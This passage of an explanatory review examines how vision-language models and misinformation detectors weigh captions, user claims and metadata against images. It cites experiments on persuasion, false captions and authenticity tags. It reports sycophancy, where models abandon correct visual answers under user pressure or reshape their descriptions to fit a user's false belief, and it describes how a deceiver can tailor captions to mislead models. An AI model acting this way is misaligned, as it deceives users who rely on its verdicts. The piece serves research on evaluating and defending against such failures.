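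| *π*₀ | The prior: the log-odds when the model has only the question | 0 |

The example gives

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0 = 1.8 − 1.6 = +0.2

Log-odds *s* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)). For *s* = 0.2 this is about 0.55, so the text's answer has a 55% chance even though the image carries more weight. With both weights at 1, the log-odds would be +1 and the chance 73%. The extra weight on the image reduces the text's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because the text is stronger.

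The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the text and image are independent given the true answer, their contributions add to the prior, and both weights are 1. Barua and colleagues let the weights vary because a model may give a source more or less weight when it has both than when it has that source alone.

Blurring an image can lower the chance of the image's answer much more when text contradicts it. Suppose, with both weights at 1 and no prior, that the text contributes +4 to the log-odds of its own answer and a sharp image contributes −6. Blurring the image changes its −6 to −2. Without the text, the chance of the image's answer falls only from 99.8% to 88%. With the text, the total log-odds go from −2 to +2, and the chance of the image's answer falls from 88% to 12%.

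Barua and colleagues tested the formula on four small open models with 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six strengths, from none to heavy, and replaced 0% to 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, in steps of 20%, which made 36 combinations per question. For each question, they recorded the probabilities of the two candidate answers when the model had the question alone, with the text, with the image, or with both.

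They fitted the weights using only the 11 combinations in which at most one source was damaged. They then used these weights to predict the log-odds for the other 25 combinations, on questions not used for fitting. *R*², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash, but only 0.69 for Gemma 3 4B.

An alternative rule that follows only the source with the more confident answer had an *R*² lower by 0.22 to 0.35, which suggests that the models blend the two sources. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered *R*² by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the effect of the text depend on the image raised *R*² by at most 0.001, so a weighted sum is a good approximation.

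The researchers also tested the weights with other kinds of damage, blacking out parts of the images and making the passages vaguer while keeping them fluent. The weights from the original experiment predicted the results almost as well as newly fitted ones, with *R*² within 0.021.

With undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, depending on the model and the dataset, as the passages state their answers outright while the model has to work out what the image shows. But Qwen3.5 and GLM gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images. If text-heavy training by itself made models overweight text, these ratios should be above 1.

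Qwen3.5's results on real-world scenes resemble the invented example. Its text evidence averaged 4.77, with a weight of 0.48, and its image evidence averaged −1.65, with a weight of 0.71. With a prior of −0.10, the formula gives about +1.0, or a 73% chance that the model's answer matches the text. On documents, where a legible image is very informative, the same model tended to follow the image. It gave image evidence more weight than text evidence in both cases, so the difference came mainly from the evidence itself.

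This settles much, but not all, of the dispute over which source dominates. Ghosh and colleagues' reversal between arithmetic and charts remained after a correction for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of evidence, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still get it right. Measuring the text and image evidence (*e*ₜ and *e*ᵥ) on those conflicts would show whether the evidence or the weights changed.

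The formula also describes a choice between two given answers, while chatbots write their own. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason before choosing between the same two answers, the choices matched the measured preference in 75% to 82% of cases. They counted only cases in which a model chose the same answer after they swapped the answer labels.

### Does following the text show a bias towards text?

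Concluding that a model is biased towards text because it followed the text requires several premises that a text-dominance score does not establish.

Saying that text overrode an image assumes that the image alone would have led the model to a different answer. In Barua and colleagues' data, the undamaged image alone favoured the intended answer in only 69% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In the others, the model had misread the picture or the picture was ambiguous, so there was little for the text to override. Deng and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing each model's own answers from the two sources.

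The argument also holds only if text and image were equally strong evidence, and they clearly weren't. A model that weighted the two equally would still follow the text most of the time if the text supplied three times as much evidence.

An image can also conflict with a model's prior, meaning what the model expects from the wording alone. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill the gap in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The wording suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

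Even without a false caption, the wording of a sentence can lead a model to choose a wrong word and keep it despite the picture. In tests of such cases, Gemma 3 4B still recognised the right activity 93% of the time and who was doing what 88% of the time. But it rejected false alternatives, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time, compared with 60% when the picture had corrected its answer.

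If all the premises hold, a heavier weight on text is the only explanation consistent with the formula. That explanation is sometimes correct. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text 1.45 times the weight it gave images when tested on photographs. The ratio was almost exactly 1 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that larger language models follow corrupted text less.

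However, a low weight on text doesn't show that a model is sceptical enough. The text evidence *e*ₜ measures the model's confidence in a passage when nothing contradicts it. A model that accepted every caption as true would have a very large *e*ₜ but could still give text less weight than images. Some of the "blind faith" may therefore be in *e*ₜ, which a comparison of weights doesn't measure.

The right size for *e*ₜ depends partly on which wrong answers a source tends to give. In the earlier example of an account that is right half the time, a caption naming Tel Aviv should add 4.6 to the log-odds if the account's errors are spread evenly over 99 other cities, but only 0.1 if nine in ten errors name Tel Aviv. Average text evidence in Barua and colleagues' main experiments ranged from 3.2 to 12.0. An anonymous wartime caption would not justify values that high, though a caption from a careful,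 honest source might.

### When a deceiver chooses the text

These experiments used text fixed in advance, but someone who wants to mislead can keep rewriting a caption until it works. That person therefore controls *e*ₜ, while *e*ᵥ depends on what the picture shows.

Barua and colleagues rewrote passages to make them progressively vaguer. One original says that the brand name "Rossignol" is clearly visible on a skier's skis. In weaker versions the name is only faintly visible, then the skis come from a well-known French brand, and finally the passage mentions no brand. A deceiver can always use the most specific version, which takes no more effort to write.

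According to the formula, the text's answer becomes the more likely one when

*e*ₜ > (*β*ᵥ × |*e*ᵥ| − *π*₀) / *β*ₜ

The table applies this to the earlier invented weights, with no prior, and then to a model that gives text half as much weight.

| What the picture shows | *e*ᵥ | Text evidence needed when *β*ₜ = 0.6 | Text evidence needed when *β*ₜ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence against the text | −8 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
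| Some evidence against the text | −2 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Nothing that bears on the question | 0 | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |

Giving text less weight makes a model less likely to be misled by a false caption when the picture contains evidence against it. It doesn't help with cases in the last row, where questions about the city or date of a night-time fire often belong. Only ignoring the text entirely would help there, but that would also discard true captions.

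Adding detail to misleading text may help only up to a point, since an overly elaborate caption might look suspicious. Barua and colleagues did not test for such a limit, because they made their passages less specific but never more so. Still, in Qraitem and colleagues' attack, tailored detail misled GPT-4V far more often than a random wrong name did. A user who argues for a false claim could supply the same kind of detail.

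Detail in a caption is good evidence when the writer is honest, because someone who hadn't seen a brand name would be unlikely to write it down, but a liar can write it without having seen it. If a deceiver would caption the footage "Tel Aviv" whichever city it came from, the caption is equally likely for every city, so the correct *e*ₜ is zero, however many street names the caption includes.

A deceiver also breaks the assumption that text and image are independent. Someone who wants to show a missile strike on Tel Aviv will look for footage that looks like one, such as the exploding warehouse in Maywood. The footage then matches the caption because the deceiver chose it to fit. A model that counts the two as separate evidence for a strike will be too confident, even if it weights each correctly.

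To allow for this, a model would have to adjust *e*ₜ according to who wrote the text and why, which it can't determine from the text alone. Specific claims are still risky for a deceiver, because a checker can look up a named street.

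## Claims stated by the person asking

When misled readers repeat a false caption in their questions, sometimes without noticing, the model receives it as the user's own claim.

### Three ways to ask the same question

| How the user asks | About context | About authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | "Where was this fire filmed?" | "Is this photo real or AI-generated?" |
| A question that presupposes an answer | "Which part of Tel Aviv is this fire in?" | "Which AI program made this photo?" |
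| A question with a third party's description | "A post says this fire is in Tel Aviv. Where was it filmed?" | "A post says AI made this photo. Is it real or AI-generated?" |

A presupposing question takes a doubtful claim for granted. If a user asks which district of Tel Aviv a fire is in, a model that names a district has accepted that the fire is in Tel Aviv, although the user never asked it to check. The model can avoid this only by correcting the question. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests whether models do so. Each conversation has ten questions about one object in an image. The first three describe the object correctly and the other seven repeat the same wrong description, so the test also shows whether a model that corrects the description at first stops doing so later.

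Someone who passes on a third party's description hasn't endorsed it, and may well want to know if it is true. A user can also state a belief outright ("I think this is Tel Aviv"). In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three soccer players in an image when the question was neutral, but both said two when the user hinted that there were two.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrasing the user's input as a question rather than an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic the models appeared. A result for one wording may therefore not hold for another.

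The value of a user's claim as evidence depends on how the user learned it. Someone who filmed a fire is a witness, but someone who only read the caption adds no evidence to it. A model that receives both the caption and that reader's question may treat the repeated claim as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Pleasing the user or believing the text

A model might repeat a user's mistake because of sycophancy or because of trust in supplied context, and the wrong answer is the same in both cases. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with users because training rewarded answers that pleased them. Trust in supplied context means treating a statement in the prompt as evidence, whoever made it.

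Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate sycophancy from in-context updating using multiple-choice questions without images. They took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, which is consistent with sycophancy. But they followed an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

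The researchers also varied whether the user or only an independent grader would read the model's answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, even though a model that agrees to please the user has less reason to do so when the user won't see the answer.

This is decent evidence that the models were not tailoring their answers to please their audience. It can't rule out that training gave them a habit of agreeing regardless of who is reading. In both cases, the prompts also told the models that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any flattery.

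A user's own credentials seem to matter much less than an outside expert's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that language models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed beginner or advanced expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

Models that defer less to users also tend to defer less to good sources. In a comparison where half the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from sources described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts warning against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. When they set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, corrections from reliable sources also had less effect.

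*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* reports that training a model that takes images to resist misleading users also made it resist users who were right. This is a problem for image verification, because a model that ignores a user's false caption may also ignore a correct community note that a user passes on.

*Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that larger vision-language models were mostly more sycophantic but less swayed by authority. This suggests that the two tendencies don't both come from a general tendency to believe the prompt, since they would then probably rise and fall together.

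### Arguing against a clear picture

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user argues against something a picture plainly shows. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. This makes their dataset, ConText-VQA, a good test of claim deference, where a model lets a claim override visual evidence it can otherwise read correctly.

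For each question, the researchers chose the wrong option that the models found most plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four kinds of message in its favour, and human reviewers sent unclear ones back to be rewritten. In one picture the highest bird is flying, and the messages claim that it is sitting:

- The repetition message simply insists that the answer is "sitting".
- The logical message claims that the bird's wings are folded and points to the lack of motion blur.
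- The credibility message comes from a self-described data scientist who has used image analysis tools.
- The emotional message dwells on the calm and tranquillity of the scene.

The models had to pick one of the options without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, all of which started at 100%. The last column gives the average across the four kinds of message after up to four rounds of persuasion.

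| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.6 | 18.3 |
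| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 12.0 |

Across all eleven models, a single message cut accuracy from 100% to 51.7% on average. Later messages lowered it less. Even where InternVL3-8B kept the right answer, its confidence fell. The share of the questions on which it was over 99% confident dropped from 84.9% to 38.8% after four rounds.

The logical messages lowered accuracy the most overall, to 43.5%. They often misdescribe the picture, as with the bird's folded wings, so the model has to reject a false observation as well as a false conclusion.

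Zhang and colleagues conclude that commercial models are especially weak against repetition, perhaps because developers train them heavily to follow instructions. This weakness appears in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted repetition better than anything else, and GPT-4o mini gave way to every kind of message. The instruction-following explanation is still plausible for GPT-4o. A user who insists that the answer "should be" sitting may seem to be telling the model what to output, and the format did not allow the model to object.

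A reminder to examine the image carefully raised the four commercial models' average accuracy by only 4.4 to 8.6 points.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some older ones agreed with most false statements. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) tested whether models could judge statements about images as true or false. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 78% of plainly false ones, such as a couch being above a teddy bear, and Qwen-VL-chat accepted 75%. When Thube reversed a statement, for example by swapping "left" and "right", LLaVA-1.5 changed its verdict only 1.2% of the time and Qwen-VL-chat only 3.1%.

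A model that tends to agree with the person asking might answer yes to both "Is this real?" and "Is this AI-generated?". A tester who asked only the first question, and only about genuine photographs, would wrongly conclude that the model can tell real images from AI-generated ones.

### When false text raises the score

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied contextual sycophancy, in which a model accepts accompanying text that contradicts the image. The term is an analogy with agreeing with a user's stated belief, but here the claim is a sentence labelled "Context", much like a pasted caption.

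The test has 998 cases, half with ordinary photographs and half with AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a correct answer and several sentences of context for each picture. The false sentence describes what one would normally expect to see. Two milder versions make the same claim with less detail or with hedging ("The scene resembles a woman holding balloons").

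When there was context, the prompt included an instruction to prioritise the image if it conflicted with the context. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 499 strange pictures.

| Model | Image only | Hedged false text | Less detailed false text | Detailed false text | True text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 29.3 |
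| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 22.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 60.1 |

GPT-5.1 fits the usual account that false text misleads models. Its answers adopted the detailed false text 92% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 7.9%. But the milder false text helped it, and the other five models all did better with the detailed false text than with no text. Those five also did better with it than with the true text, which is very strange if the test simply measures how well a model reads a picture.

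The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Many ask what is *usually* the case, such as what food people usually heat in a microwave. The expected answer is "ice cream", because that is what the picture shows, but "leftovers" is also a good answer to the question as written. When the text is false, it conflicts with the picture, and the prompt includes an instruction to follow the picture in a conflict. A model may therefore take the question to be about the picture. True text creates no conflict, so the model has less reason to depart from the literal question. The image-only prompt had no instruction about conflicts.

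Lai and Huang suggest that vague text may help by pointing to the right subject without imposing an answer. However, it did not help GPT-5.1 on ordinary photographs, where the model's accuracy was 64.0% without text, 64.1% with hedged false text, and 39.1% with detailed false text.

Two thirds of the detailed sentences also explicitly described the image, compared with 5% of the less detailed ones. The collapse could therefore come from the specific details, the claim to be describing the image, or both.

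The researchers then had GPT-4o generate new text for 100 of the odd pictures, keeping the pictures and the right answers the same. GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the new false text, compared with 7.9% in the main test, and 93.0% with the new true text, compared with 17.8%. Because replacing the true text also raised the score so much, the original false text can't have been the only problem.

GPT-5.1 followed false text 92% of the time when tested with one prompt and one writer's questions and sentences, so it would be wrong to quote the figure without those conditions. Even the direction of the effect varied between models. The main test shows that a model can fail almost completely despite an explicit instruction to trust the image, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real captions.

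The same caution applies to ConText-VQA, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages and was also the model most resistant to them. Its own arguments may have been easier for it to reject, though GPT-4o also resisted the three more elaborate kinds of message fairly well.

Lai and Huang also tried having the model describe the picture before any text arrived, which greatly improved GPT-5.1's accuracy.

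### When the claim is about authenticity

In *Text Over Image*, an extended version of the conference paper *Beyond Visual Forensics*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how much a patient's record affects judgments about medical images. They used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and paired each genuine image with a version that an AI model had edited to show a different diagnosis.

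Seventeen models classified each image as real or fake. The basic record contained patient details and findings. Other versions each added one field: "Source: Hospital", "Source: AI-preprocessed", or a tag labeling the image as edited with Nano Banana, Google's image editor.

The Nano Banana tag lowered accuracy on genuine images by 61.1 points on average. MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, went from accepting 97.6% of genuine X-rays in one collection to accepting none. The vaguer "AI-preprocessed" tag also lowered accuracy, but by less.

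The Nano Banana tag raised detection of the edited images by about 60 points. It made the models more likely to answer "fake" whether or not the image was genuine, so the increase didn't mean they had become better at seeing edits. Many of them detected few of the fakes from the image alone. Adding even the basic record, which contained no information about the source, could lower detection further. One InternVL model detected 32.4% of the edited skin images without a record and 10.0% with one.

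The hospital tag barely affected verdicts on genuine images. Among fakes that models had caught with the basic record, the tag changed 46% to 75% of verdicts to "real", depending on the collection. There were few such fakes, so these percentages are less alarming than they look.

The models were not necessarily wrong to rely on the tag, because a record stating that someone edited an image with AI is normally strong evidence, and the prompt asked for a verdict that weighed everything. In this test the tag carried no information, since the researchers attached it to genuine and edited images alike, but a model that saw one image at a time had no way to detect this. The tag had a very large effect on the models' verdicts. Whether that effect would be excessive in a hospital depends on how often real records are wrong and who can change them. In an insurance claim, for example, the person who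 submits a forged scan might also be able to submit a forged record.

The models also gave a second verdict, meant to rest on the image alone. General-purpose and commercial models often changed their overall verdict on a genuine image to "fake" but kept the image verdict at "real". In medical models, the two verdicts more often changed together, which suggests that the tag had also altered the model's account of the image.

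A user's claim can also distort a model's reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) treats two behaviors as signs of sycophancy: describing visual features to fit the user's wrong belief, and working out the right answer from the image but then switching to the user's answer without citing new visual evidence. The first is harder for a user to notice because the explanation agrees with the verdict.

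When Chiu and colleagues told MedGemma-27B to ignore the source field, the model corrected only 1.8% to 28.3% of the verdicts that the Nano Banana tag had overturned. A procedure that compared the tagged verdict with one given when the field read "Unknown", and also consulted a verdict from the image alone, corrected at least 99%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tested the procedure only on images that the model had judged correctly before they added the tag.

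Signs of authenticity are subtler in news items. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built DeceptionDecoded, a set of 12,000 image-caption pairs based on real news. GPT-4o wrote faithful or misleading captions, or descriptions from which another model generated replacement images. The 14 models tested compared each item with a trustworthy article and decided whether it was meant to mislead, which is a broader question than authenticity or context.

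Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93.0% of the captions with major distortions and 72.0% of those with subtle ones. With misleading images, the rates were 73.9% and 53.3%. GPT-4o mini caught only 18.8% of the subtly misleading captions but correctly passed 95.7% of the faithful ones, so it accepted most captions in both groups.

Wu and colleagues report that the models relied on superficial cues, including whether the caption matched the picture, the style of the writing, and hints that the item was authentic. A deceiver can easily supply all of these cues. They also report that restyling the text or adding persuasive prompts made the models considerably less accurate.

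None of these experiments has a user simply say "this is real" or "this is AI-generated" before asking about a news photograph. The medical audit put the claim in a record. Lee and colleagues printed it on the image and found that a bare label can overturn many verdicts, but they did not test the same claim coming from the user. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a trained detector that often flagged human-made posts whose text mentioned AI tools, though mentioning a tool is not the same as saying it made the post.

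Other studies vary how the user asks, without adding a claim. *Can ChatGPT Detect DeepFakes?* (2024) used parallel requests such as "Tell me if this is an AI-generated image" and "Tell me if this is a real image". In *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave contradictory verdicts on 22.3% of images across prompts that directed it to different aspects of the picture. Replacing "fake" with "generated" improved accuracy and reduced refusals in all four models tested. Testers therefore need to know how much verdicts vary between neutral wordings before attributing a change to the user's claim.

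ConText-VQA gives some reason to expect a large effect, since users could argue models out of answers that the picture made clear, and a good fake offers much weaker visual evidence. But asking whether a photo is real also draws attention to the disputed claim, which might make a model more careful. A direct test would use genuine and generated photographs, and have the user call each one real, call it AI-generated, or say nothing. Attributing the same words to a third party would show how much of the effect depended on the claim coming from the user.

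## Reliance on text in trained misinformation detectors

A multimodal misinformation detector is a classifier that takes a picture and its caption and returns a label, such as "true" or "false". Researchers train it on thousands of labeled image-caption pairs. Unlike a chatbot, it does only this task and returns the label without an explanation.

In a typical detector, one encoder turns the picture into a vector and another does the same for the caption. A classifier takes both vectors and computes the probability of each label. Training rewards correct predictions whether or not the classifier compares the picture with the caption. If the false captions in the training data are worded differently from the true ones, the classifier can learn that difference and ignore the pictures.

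A detector that relies on text may reject a caption because its wording resembles that of false captions in the training data, whatever the picture shows. This differs from text dominance in general-purpose models, where the model's output follows the text's claims.

### How wording can give the label away

Whether the wording alone is enough to detect a false pair depends largely on where the false pairs come from. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors on several datasets and tested each one on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the datasets. For detectors that took both image and text, it shows the better of two designs. In the first three datasets, the true pairs are photographs and captions from news outlets.

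| Source of the false pairs | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine captions and photographs, mixed at random within a topic | 50.0 | 50.0 | 96.6 |
| Genuine captions with names, places or dates swapped | 82.6 | 52.1 | 91.2 |
| News photographs with misleading captions from Reddit | 90.1 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| Misleading posts from Reddit | 90.9 | 90.1 | 95.1 |

Random mixing reduces a text-only detector to chance, because every caption is genuine and only its pairing with the image is wrong. Swapping names can leave clues in the text, since the new name may not fit the rest of the sentence. In the third dataset, every true caption comes from a news outlet and every false one from Reddit, so a detector can do well just by distinguishing the two writing styles.

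Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term "asymmetric misinformation" for posts in which either the text or the image carries the falsehood and the other adds little. Their example is a claim that dead people had turned up to vote, posted with a loosely related image. A text-only detector can legitimately reject this claim, so posts like it can't be used to test whether a detector checks images.

### Testing what a detector uses

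Four tests can show how much a detector depends on each input:

1. Train one detector on captions alone and another on images alone, then compare them with a detector trained on both. If the text-only detector does as well, the dataset doesn't require the pictures.
2. Train a detector on both inputs and blank one of them at test time. The loss of accuracy shows how much that detector depended on the missing input.
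3. Replace the image with one from another post. If accuracy hardly changes, the detector was not checking whether image and caption fit.
4. Measure how much each input reduces the detector's uncertainty about the label.

For the fourth test, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*, define the information gain from the image as

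*H*(label | text) − *H*(label | image, text)

where *H* is entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the possible labels. Suppose a detector gives a post a 90% chance of being false when it has both inputs, 80% with the text alone and 50% with the image alone. With logarithms to base 2, the entropies are 0.47, 0.72 and 1 bit. The image's gain is 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25 bits, and the text's gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, about twice as much.

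Entropy measures how confident a detector is, which may have little to do with whether it is right. Without text, one of Wang and colleagues' detectors confidently classified nearly every post in one dataset as real. Its entropy was low, so this measure understated how much the missing text mattered.

### COSMOS

The test set from *COSMOS* (2021) was one of the first to use real misinformation. It has 1,700 examples, half from the fact-checking site Snopes and half from credible news sources. Each example has an image and two captions, and a detector has to decide whether the captions conflict about what the image shows, but doesn't have to identify which caption is false.

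The second caption in the Snopes examples often gives away the answer. For example, the second caption for a picture of a supposed trampoline bridge across the Seine describes it as a concept design from an architecture competition. In an earlier study, *Synthetic Misinformers* (2023), the VERITE researchers argued that the 88% accuracy reported for COSMOS was therefore unrepresentative. They kept only the first caption, which is closer to what people see on social media, and tested detectors trained on 18 kinds of data.

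The best detector that used both image and text was right 58.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and it caught only 41.9% of the false pairs. The best text-only detector was right 59.1% of the time. The difference is only 17 pairs and could easily be chance, but these results give little evidence that the images helped.

VERITE reports a much wider gap on COSMOS, where a text-only detector trained on news captions and misleading Reddit captions scored 72.6%. Two detectors trained on the same data but given both text and images scored 66.9% and 61.8%. COSMOS also takes its true captions from news outlets, so the difference in style that the text-only detector learned in training probably helped it on the test. One detector that used both text and images gave different verdicts on two nearly identical false captions.

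Papadopoulos and colleagues also checked 200 COSMOS pairs by hand. The caption misdescribed the picture in only 52% of them. In 41%, the picture merely illustrated a false claim, and in the other 7%, the caption reinforced a misleading image.

A dataset can also be biased towards the image. VMU-Twitter, an older collection, has 16,440 training posts that share just 410 images, many of them manipulated. An image-only detector scored 83.7% on its test posts, while the same design using both image and text scored 80.5%. When the researchers gave another detector one image with three different captions, it labelled all three pairs "true".

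### VERITE and modality balancing

The VERITE test set reuses images and captions so that neither alone is enough to predict the label. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this modality balancing, because researchers refer to image and text as "modalities". For example, if a photo of a fire in Glasgow and a photo of a fire in Tel Aviv are each paired with the captions for both fires, every photo and every caption appears once in a correct pair and once in a mismatched pair.

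| Image | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in Glasgow | "A fire in Glasgow" | True |
| Fire in Glasgow | "A fire in Tel Aviv" | False |
| Fire in Tel Aviv | "A fire in Tel Aviv" | True |
| Fire in Tel Aviv | "A fire in Glasgow" | False |

A text-only detector must give the same verdict whenever it gets the same caption. The Tel Aviv caption is false in the second pair and true in the third, so the detector gets one of them right and the other wrong whichever verdict it gives. The same is true of the Glasgow caption, so every text-only rule gets exactly two of the four pairs right. That includes the rule that wartime captions naming Tel Aviv tend to be false, even though it might be useful on X. An image-only detector also gets exactly two of the four right, for the same reason.

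VERITE has only three kinds of image-caption pair. The researchers collected an image, its true caption and its false caption from each of 338 Snopes and Reuters fact-checks. This gave 338 true pairs and 338 miscaptioned pairs. They then searched for similar but wrong images to go with the true captions, which gave 324 more false pairs.

Each false caption therefore appears only once, and all false captions have the same label. A text-only detector that recognised every false caption would classify all the miscaptioned pairs and all the true pairs correctly, and score 67.6%. To make the captions harder to tell apart, the researchers removed words such as "supposedly" and gave true and false captions the same grammatical form.

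The detectors had to choose among the three kinds of pair, so always answering "true" would score 33.8%. The best text-only detector scored 43.7%, the best image-only detector 37.5%, and the best detector using both 52.1%.

Tests on two kinds of pair at a time show that the balancing works better for wrong-image pairs than for miscaptioned ones. Wrong-image pairs share their captions with true pairs, and text-only detectors scored between 46.5% and 50.6% at telling the two apart, while a detector given both text and image reached 72.7%. Miscaptioned pairs have their own captions, and in the test that included them, the best text-only detector scored 64.8%, slightly more than any detector given both inputs, so editing the captions had not removed every clue.

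### Two studies that disagree

Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on three datasets and concluded that text contributes far more than images to detection. Blanking the image or replacing it with one from another post usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Doing the same to the text reduced accuracy much more, and sometimes left the detector nearly useless. They suggest that a post's text covers the whole story, while its image shows only one scene.

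Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three classifiers and three ways of joining the inputs to build 225 detectors for each of three other datasets. Removing the text at test time lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on average, while removing the image lowered it by 16.9. Removing the image lowered accuracy more than removing the text did in 82.4% of the comparisons.

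| Dataset | Study | Contents | Which input mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | Wang and colleagues | Long celebrity stories, mostly with photographs of people | Text |
| Weibo | Wang and colleagues | Posts from an official news agency, and debunked rumours | Text |
| Twitter | Wang and colleagues | 13,924 posts that share 514 images | Text |
| MiRAGeNews | Sharma and Patil | News pairs, including AI-generated ones | Image (26.6 points lost without it, 8.5 without text) |
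| MMFakeBench | Sharma and Patil | False text, false images and mismatched pairs | Image (10.0 against 5.3) |
| VLDBench | Sharma and Patil | News articles with images | Image (14.2 against 3.5) |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the labels mean. In GossipCop, the label marks whether a story about a celebrity is true, and the same portrait could go with a true story or a false one. On Weibo, the true posts come from the news agency Xinhua, so a formal style may be enough to identify them. MiRAGeNews contains AI-generated news, so an image encoder can detect traces of the generator, much as pixel-level forgery detectors do.

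The detectors also differed. Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the rest of the detector, so it could adapt to the wording of each dataset. Sharma and Patil froze both encoders and trained only the final classifier. They also cut the text off at 64 tokens, compared with 128 for Wang and colleagues, so their detectors may have received little more than the opening of each VLDBench article.

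The Twitter results suggest that the datasets can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' Twitter dataset and VMU-Twitter appear to come from the same collection, since both have 514 images, yet VERITE found that images alone worked best on VMU-Twitter. The two versions contain different numbers of posts, and Wang and colleagues' detectors were right only about two thirds of the time, compared with about 80% in VERITE. How researchers select and split the posts and train the detectors may be enough to reverse the result.

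Accuracy also exaggerates some of the losses Sharma and Patil report, because they blanked inputs in detectors trained on both images and text. Without images, one detector's accuracy on MiRAGeNews fell from 91.9% to 64.6%. But its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, fell only from 97.0% to 87.3%. The detector could still separate fakes from genuine items fairly well using the captions, and its errors came mostly from a misplaced threshold. This doesn't reverse the finding, since removing the image also lowered AUROC more than removing the text did in 80.0% of comparisons.

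Relying on images didn't give these detectors a general ability to check images. Detectors trained and tested on MiRAGeNews averaged about 88% accuracy. Those trained on VLDBench scored 51.4% on the same test, though they too had relied mainly on images.

### Bias in individual posts

An average over a dataset can hide big differences between posts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to classify each post automatically as biased towards the image, biased towards the text, or balanced. They combined three measures by majority vote.

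The simplest measure borrows the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. A detector scores *V*, the number of inputs it received, if its verdict is right, and zero if it is wrong. The two inputs then get the following credit:

image: ½ [*V*(image) + *V*(both) − *V*(text)]

text: ½ [*V*(text) + *V*(both) − *V*(image)]

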